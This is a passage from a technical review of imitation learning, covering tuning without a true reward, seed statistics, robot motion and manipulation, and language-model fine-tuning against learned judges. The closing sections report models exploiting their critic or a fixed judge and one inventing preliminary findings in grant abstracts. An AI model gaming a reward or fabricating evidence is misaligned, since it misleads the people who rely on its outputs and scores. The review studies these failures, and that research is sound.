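AIRL returned −110 on Ant and 722 on Walker2d, compared with the expert's 2,408 and 2,673. Gleave and colleagues note that the original AIRL paper used a custom Ant and never tested Walker2d. But AIRL matched the expert on HalfCheetah and Hopper, so its near-total failure in the f-IRL paper isn't a general property of the method. DAgger's 0.19 on Hopper is just as strange, since theory favours a learner that can get corrections from the expert, and it shows that even careful, well-tested code can produce a bad score for a good method.

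### Tuning with a reward the learner is supposed to lack

The large sweep and the equal-budget study both chose or judged settings by the true return, but anyone who had the true reward could train on it directly. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) measured how much choosing settings this way helps.

They trained cloning, adversarial imitation and PWIL on nine MuJoCo and Adroit tasks, with 100 random configurations and five seeds for each combination of method and task. They then simulated a practitioner who tries 25 of the configurations and keeps the policy that looks best by some measure, and repeated this 100 times. The measures that need no true reward included:

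- the error in the policy's actions on the demonstrated states;
- the Wasserstein distance between the states the policy visits and those in the demonstrations;
- how unfamiliar the policy's behaviour looks to a network trained on the demonstrations;
- the return under the method's own learned reward.

Choosing settings by the distance between states worked best for all three methods. On average, choosing both the method and its settings this way gave returns similar to the demonstrator's on both sets of tasks, so it is often possible to tune an imitation method without the true reward. But each method on its own did much worse on the hand tasks when tuned without it, so published scores on those tasks can greatly overstate what a user would get.

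Learned return was a poor guide to performance, as expected for adversarial imitation, where the reward changes during training. In 2023, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank found that the learned rewards of their three failing methods rose during training, as they should in a successful run.

Action error also did worse than state distance, which seems to conflict with Foster and colleagues' finding that held-out loss tracked a clone's return very well. However, Foster and colleagues followed a single cloning run on Walker2d and used log loss, whereas Hussenot and colleagues used squared error to choose between many configurations on many tasks. Using action error to choose between methods also favours cloning, because cloning minimises it. But state distance requires running the policy, which gives up part of cloning's advantage. It also needs a sensible measure of how far apart two states are,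 which is harder to define for camera images than for joint angles.

Another option is to tune on a task that has a reward and reuse the settings on one that doesn't. The next table compares normalised scores for settings tuned on the same task and settings tuned on Hopper.

| Task | Cloning, same task | Cloning, from Hopper | Adversarial, same task | Adversarial, from Hopper | PWIL, same task | PWIL, from Hopper |
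|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.55 | 0.42 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Walker2d | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.01 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.12 | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| Humanoid | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.06 | 1.32 | 0.72 |

Adversarial imitation was the best or nearly the best method when tuned on the task itself, but the worst on three of the four tasks when tuned on Hopper. Cloning's performance fell much less. Adversarial settings transferred better from Ant, scoring 1.09 on Hopper and 1.00 on HalfCheetah, so borrowed settings should come from a harder task, or from several. Transfer improved with each additional tuning task, but even tuning on all the other tasks in the suite did worse than using state distance on the task of interest.

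Scores above 1 are somewhat suspect, because there is no reason to expect a method that copies an expert to beat it. Hussenot and colleagues consider such scores an artefact of selection. Picking the best of 25 runs by true return favours runs that happened to exceed the expert.

Tuning also uses environment steps that sample-efficiency figures leave out. Each adversarial run in this study took a million steps, so trying 25 configurations took 25 million, as many as Ho and Ermon's original GAIL used on Hopper. On a real robot, these extra steps could cancel most of the gains in sample efficiency from newer algorithms.

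### What three or five seeds can establish

A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights, and two seeds can produce very different policies. Many of the comparisons covered so far, including several from 2025 and 2026, use only three seeds. For each number of seeds, the middle column of the table gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval for the mean, assuming roughly bell-shaped scores. The last column gives the chance that none of the seeds produces a failure that affects 30% of runs.

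| Runs | Half-width, in standard deviations | Chance of missing the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 34% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 3% |

Maximum-likelihood IRL's 31-point lead on HalfCheetah came from three runs with a spread of 250. If that spread is a standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval extends about 620 points either side of the mean, so the lead is not evidence that the method is better. Differences as large as GAIL's lead over GMMIL in 2023 don't need this check. Behavioral cloning's 436-point lead over GAIL on HalfCheetah in the library benchmark also looks reliable, because it exceeds the sum of the two methods' 95% margins.

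Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend reporting the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, with a bootstrap confidence interval. Bootstrapping resamples the observed runs many times, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. They found that these intervals are too narrow with three runs, and that many claimed improvements on the DeepMind Control suite may be spurious.

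Three runs are too few to give a reliable 95% bootstrap interval for the mean on a single task. A bootstrap resample consists entirely of the lowest run with probability 1/27, or 3.7%, and the same is true of the highest. Both exceed the 2.5% left in each tail, so the interval stretches from the lowest run to the highest. All three runs fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so for a symmetric distribution the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time. Pooling many tasks reduces the problem, but imitation papers often test only four or five.

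The interquartile mean can also hide the failures a user would most want to know about. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank used it across ten seeds in 2023, so a method that failed completely in two of the ten runs could still have received a perfect score.

Such failures are common in ordinary reinforcement learning. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC on the true reward 100 times each on 59 control tasks, 11 of them from MuJoCo. Only about 32% of the score distributions were compatible with a bell curve. Many were lopsided, and some had two peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed, and their scores all fell outside the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean.

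They recommend reporting the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs instead. As a share of the possible score, this gap averaged 29% for PPO and 20% for SAC on 21 DeepMind Control tasks, and was at most 5% in their tests of supervised learning. Adversarial imitation runs one of these algorithms on a reward that is itself changing, so its results probably vary at least as much. Cloning is supervised learning, so its training is probably steadier, but small differences between cloned policies can still grow once they control the robot.

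Running more seeds measures only the randomness within one team's set-up. Two papers' GAIL scores on Walker2d differ by a factor of four, probably because the implementations differ, and more seeds would not have removed that difference.

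## Do the results carry over to robots and language models?

On the MuJoCo benchmarks, the demonstrations include the expert's actions, the expert has the same body as the learner, and a fall wastes only computing time. Outside these benchmarks, people often have recordings of movement or finished answers without the actions that produced them. Ordinary behaviour cloning needs those actions, so it can't learn from such data. Some of the clearest successes of adversarial imitation come from data of this kind.

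### Adversarial motion priors

Motion-capture clips record how an actor's joints move but not the forces that move them. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) therefore trained the discriminator in *AMP* on pairs of consecutive states instead of state-action pairs. They wanted simulated characters to perform a task in the style of the clips, so they trained the policy on the average of a hand-written task reward and a learned style reward.

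The discriminator's output d aims for 1 on the clips and −1 on the character's own movements, and the style reward is

max(0, 1 − (d − 1)²/4)

In the two-action problem, when the learner picks each action 50% of the time, the ideal d is 0.29 for A and −0.67 for B, the same values as LS-IQ's bounded reward. The style rewards are then 0.87 and 0.31. Both become 0.75 once the learner matches the expert, so the style reward flattens as GAIL's does. The flattening matters less here because the task reward still distinguishes good behaviour from bad.

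The task reward also lets the learner do things its demonstrations don't show. In one task the clips showed people either walking or punching, never both, and the character learned to walk up to a target and then punch it. The choice of clips still mattered in another task, where the character had to move at speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. It reached 0.90 of the maximum return with a mix of walking, jogging and running clips, but only 0.46 with walking clips alone and 0.63 with running clips alone.

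For reproducing a single clip, an older method that rewards the character for matching a specific pose at each moment was more accurate on 18 of 20 motions. This fits the advice in *LocoMuJoCo* on when to use GAIL.

Several problems from the locomotion benchmarks reappeared. The gradient penalty was the most important component, and without it performance fluctuated widely during training. (Humanoid had also needed a regulariser in Orsini and colleagues' sweep.) When trained to copy a front flip, the character learned to shuffle forwards without falling. The style reward is never negative and a fall normally ended the episode, so survival bias may have contributed.

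When trained on large sets of motion clips, the policy tended to imitate a few motions and ignore the rest, even when the others would have suited the task better. This problem can't show up with the usual MuJoCo experts, which each have a single gait.

Peng and colleagues trained each policy on a simulated character for 100 to 300 million steps, which is 39 to 116 days of continuous movement at 30 decisions a second. A physical robot could hardly practise for that long, so its policy would have to learn in a simulator and then cope with the simulator's errors.

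### Fitting parts together with two arms

Precise manipulation leaves less room for error than walking. In *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation*, Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues (2024) simulated two robot arms that fit a part with four 11 mm holes onto four 10 mm pegs. They compared GAIL with plain cloning and two newer forms of cloning, the action chunking transformer (ACT) and Diffusion Policy. ACT predicts several actions at once from a short history of observations. Diffusion Policy does the same by gradually refining random noise into a sequence of actions.

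The table gives standardised returns averaged over ten policies, where 0 is the average across the whole comparison. For the last column, the researchers shifted each method's settings by up to 15% from their best values.

| Method | 50 demonstrations, no added noise | 50 demonstrations, high noise | 200 demonstrations, high noise | Shifted settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.36 | −2.43 | −0.55 | 0.35 |
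| ACT | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| GAIL | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | −1.35 |
| Scripted expert | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

GAIL beats plain cloning, as it did on MuJoCo, because practice makes it robust where the clone fails. But ACT and Diffusion Policy are just as robust, and they learn from the demonstrations alone. Drolet and colleagues credit their longer windows of observations and actions, and adding these windows to plain cloning also helped it in noisy conditions. The earlier MuJoCo comparisons mostly used clones that choose one action at a time, so they may understate what supervised learning can do.

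GAIL was also by far the most sensitive to its settings, as Hussenot and colleagues found when they moved settings between tasks. Training each GAIL policy took 128,000 practice episodes and about two days, while other methods took hours or less. Drolet and colleagues think a longer time limit would have reduced GAIL's sensitivity, but they favour ACT and Diffusion Policy for this kind of work.

The three methods with the highest returns here also had the largest Wasserstein distances from the expert, which conflicts with Hussenot and colleagues' advice to choose policies by their distance from the demonstrations. The conflict may be superficial, because the two comparisons differ. This one counted actions as well as states and included only each method's best policies, while Hussenot and colleagues had to separate good policies from bad ones.

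In robot manipulation, researchers have often solved the shortage of demonstrations by collecting more. Drolet and colleagues mention the RT-X model and its precursors, which were each trained by behavioral cloning on at least 130,000 demonstrations. At that scale, GAIL's main advantage on MuJoCo, learning from a handful of trajectories, matters much less. Whether the results carry over to driving is still unknown. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared a GAIL-style policy with cloning, but the GAIL-style policy never controlled the car, so its errors could not compound.

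### Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning on text

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. We can treat the prompt and the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to give high probability to each token of an example answer, is then behaviour cloning. The dynamics are known and deterministic because each action adds a token to the text.

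We can also treat a whole answer as a single action, which turns each prompt into a larger version of the two-action problem. The learner can't drift into the wrong states, so cloning already minimises the entire KL divergence from expert to learner. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, joint training would not improve on cloning.

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) uses this whole-answer view to analyse self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a 2024 method. SPIN trains each new version of a model to raise the probability of example answers relative to answers from an earlier version. The paper writes this as the max-min game over a reward and a policy, without the entropy term or the penalty. The model's own probabilities define the reward, so SPIN resembles ASAF, which also builds the policy into the discriminator.

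*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) compared SFT, GAIL and IQ-Learn at the token level on language models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters. Its version of IQ-Learn adds a penalty on the squared implied reward to SFT, the form derived earlier, with a single weight controlling the penalty. It needs no samples from the model. On the smallest model, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for SFT. A GAIL update took 451 milliseconds, plus a similar time to generate text.

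IQ-Learn improved accuracy slightly and the variety of answers more. On English-to-German translation, it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 32.3 to 34.6. The gain barely depended on the weight of the penalty. When the researchers cut a summarisation data set to a small fraction of its size, SFT overfitted and IQ-Learn did not. Adding an entropy bonus did not give SFT the same protection, but the ValueDICE re-examination suggests that weight decay would also have been worth testing.

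Practice added little accuracy for language models. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain this with a small navigation problem in which moves sometimes go wrong. Practice raised IQ-Learn's success rate by more than 11% when the learner could return to its path after a mistake, but the difference was within the margin of error when it couldn't. Text normally resembles the second case because a model can't delete a token it has written. It therefore largely misses one of the main benefits of practice on Hopper, which is learning to recover from mistakes.

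### Why a learned reward could help at all

It is puzzling that a learned reward ever helps if SFT uses the same data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that passing data through a reward model can only lose information, and that the learner's own samples can't create any.

Swamy and colleagues found most support for the explanation that, on some problems, a good answer is much easier to recognise than to produce. A simple reward is then enough to judge answers even though a good policy is complicated, so reinforcement learning needs to search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Li, Zhou and Zhang's bound for MB-AIL is based on the same idea. However, Swamy and colleagues studied models trained mainly on people's preferences between answers, which, unlike demonstrations, contain explicit examples of worse behaviour.

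A reward can also come from SFT. *Beyond Imitation* proves that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning and recovers a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model. Further training on this reward consistently improved how well the models followed instructions. Xu and colleagues similarly take an initial reward from a cloned robot policy. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024), which shares researchers with the work on maximum-likelihood IRL, learns a reward from fine-tuning demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues point to it as a first step towards transferring such rewards.

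### Training against a judge

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models to reason by pairing them with a learned critic. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses one model as both policy and critic. The policy works through a problem and answers it, and the critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. The method starts from the maximum-likelihood gradient described earlier, but the pairwise comparison is a practical change that the derivation does not cover.

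*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge that evaluates one answer at a time. The policy's reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the reference set, so the method is close to GAIL with D itself as the reward. The next table compares both methods with SFT and with reinforcement learning from a program that checks correctness. Scores are percentages.

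| Task | Study | SFT | Learned judge | Correctness checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | Bou | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Arithmetic puzzle in code | Bou | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Chemical notation to formula | Bou | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |
| Making 24 from four numbers, small model | Cai | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| General mathematics, small model | Cai | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| General mathematics, larger model | Cai | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

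The judge narrowly beats the checker on the first two tasks, but the differences are within the margins of error, and Bou and colleagues trained the models that used the judge for longer. The chemistry result is more interesting. A checker gives every wrong answer the same score, so a model learns nothing from a batch of wrong answers, whereas a judge can still give higher scores to those that are nearly right.

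Cai and colleagues' results fit the idea that some answers are easier to check than to generate. An expression that equals 24 is hard to find but easy to check, and on that task the small model finished only 3.3 points behind the one trained with the checker. On general mathematics, where checking an answer often means solving the problem again, the small model was almost 10 points behind.

The comparison with SFT is less straightforward because the reference data contain final answers without any working. The SFT model in effect has to give the product of two four-digit numbers directly, while the other models can write out intermediate steps. Those steps are missing from the reference data just as forces are missing from motion capture. These experiments show that a learned reward can help a model discover actions the demonstrations leave out, but not that it beats cloning when the demonstrations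 include those actions.

SFT was sometimes more accurate than the adversarial method when the data included expert reasoning, as in Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar's *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). SFT also did clearly better on the chemistry task, where Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less.

Written reasoning may also restore some of the value of practice. Cai and colleagues' model learned to try a combination, identify when the result was too high and go back, which the SFT model never did. On the 24 puzzle, their model's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens of reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, while the SFT model's accuracy stayed at 40.7% regardless of the token limit.

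### Which MuJoCo findings recur in text

Survival bias takes almost the same form in language models. A language model ends an episode when it stops generating text, and Wulfmeier and colleagues found that a GAIL policy with negative rewards can therefore learn to stop at once. With positive rewards, it often wrote summaries of the maximum permitted length, and their quality fell. Adding the SFT loss to GAIL's objective corrected this. Learning values for the end of an episode helped DAC and LS-IQ, but a similar fix did not improve IQ-Learn on text.

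GAIL is also unstable on language models. It worked on one family of models only when it started from an SFT model, and was very hard to stabilise on another. On MuJoCo, starting from a cloned policy usually made little difference. Cai and colleagues saw their policy cycle through a fixed set of tricks that exploited the critic, which kept losing its ability to detect old ones. To prevent this, they filled half of the critic's training batches with past answers, whereas replay on MuJoCo mainly reduces the amount of interaction needed with the environment. Without the replay buffer, accuracy on general mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, no better than SFT.

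The learned reward remains a poor guide to progress. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar describe runs in which the reward rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, without the model answering more questions correctly. Bou and colleagues report each model's best held-out accuracy during training, which again means selecting a model using a score the learner isn't supposed to have.

The advice on discriminator size does not carry over to language models. Orsini and colleagues found that smaller discriminators worked better with human demonstrations, but on the code puzzle, accuracy rose from 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter discriminator to 87.8% with a 32-billion-parameter one. A discriminator that can already do arithmetic can check whether answers are correct, whereas one trained from scratch on a few trajectories may just memorise them.

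There is little evidence of how useful the learned reward is. Wulfmeier and colleagues found rank correlations between IQ-Learn's reward and standard quality measures of up to 0.65 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for the accuracy of mathematical answers. Cai and colleagues reused their critic after training to pick the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament, which raised the small model's accuracy on general mathematics from 41.3% to 53.6%. But neither group trained a new model on the finished reward, as f-IRL did successfully on MuJoCo, so it remains unknown whether a reward or critic learned with one model could be used to train another.

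A fixed reward can fail badly when the policy learns to exploit it. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write research abstracts, with a fixed commercial model as the judge, and 125 of the trained model's last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. This is not a direct test of a stationary reward from inverse reinforcement learning, because the judge had not learned from the demonstrations.

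The consequences of failure also change when there is no true return to check against. In their last experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a model to write grant abstracts from titles. Biomedical researchers who saw a real and a generated abstract side by side mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training and 21% to 37% for three commercial models from mid-2026. The margin of error was 9 points, so the gain from training is uncertain for human readers, though it was large for a panel of AI judges. The model also learned to support its hypotheses with preliminary findings, as real applicants do, but it invented those findings, and a judge that sees only a title and an abstract cannot detect this.
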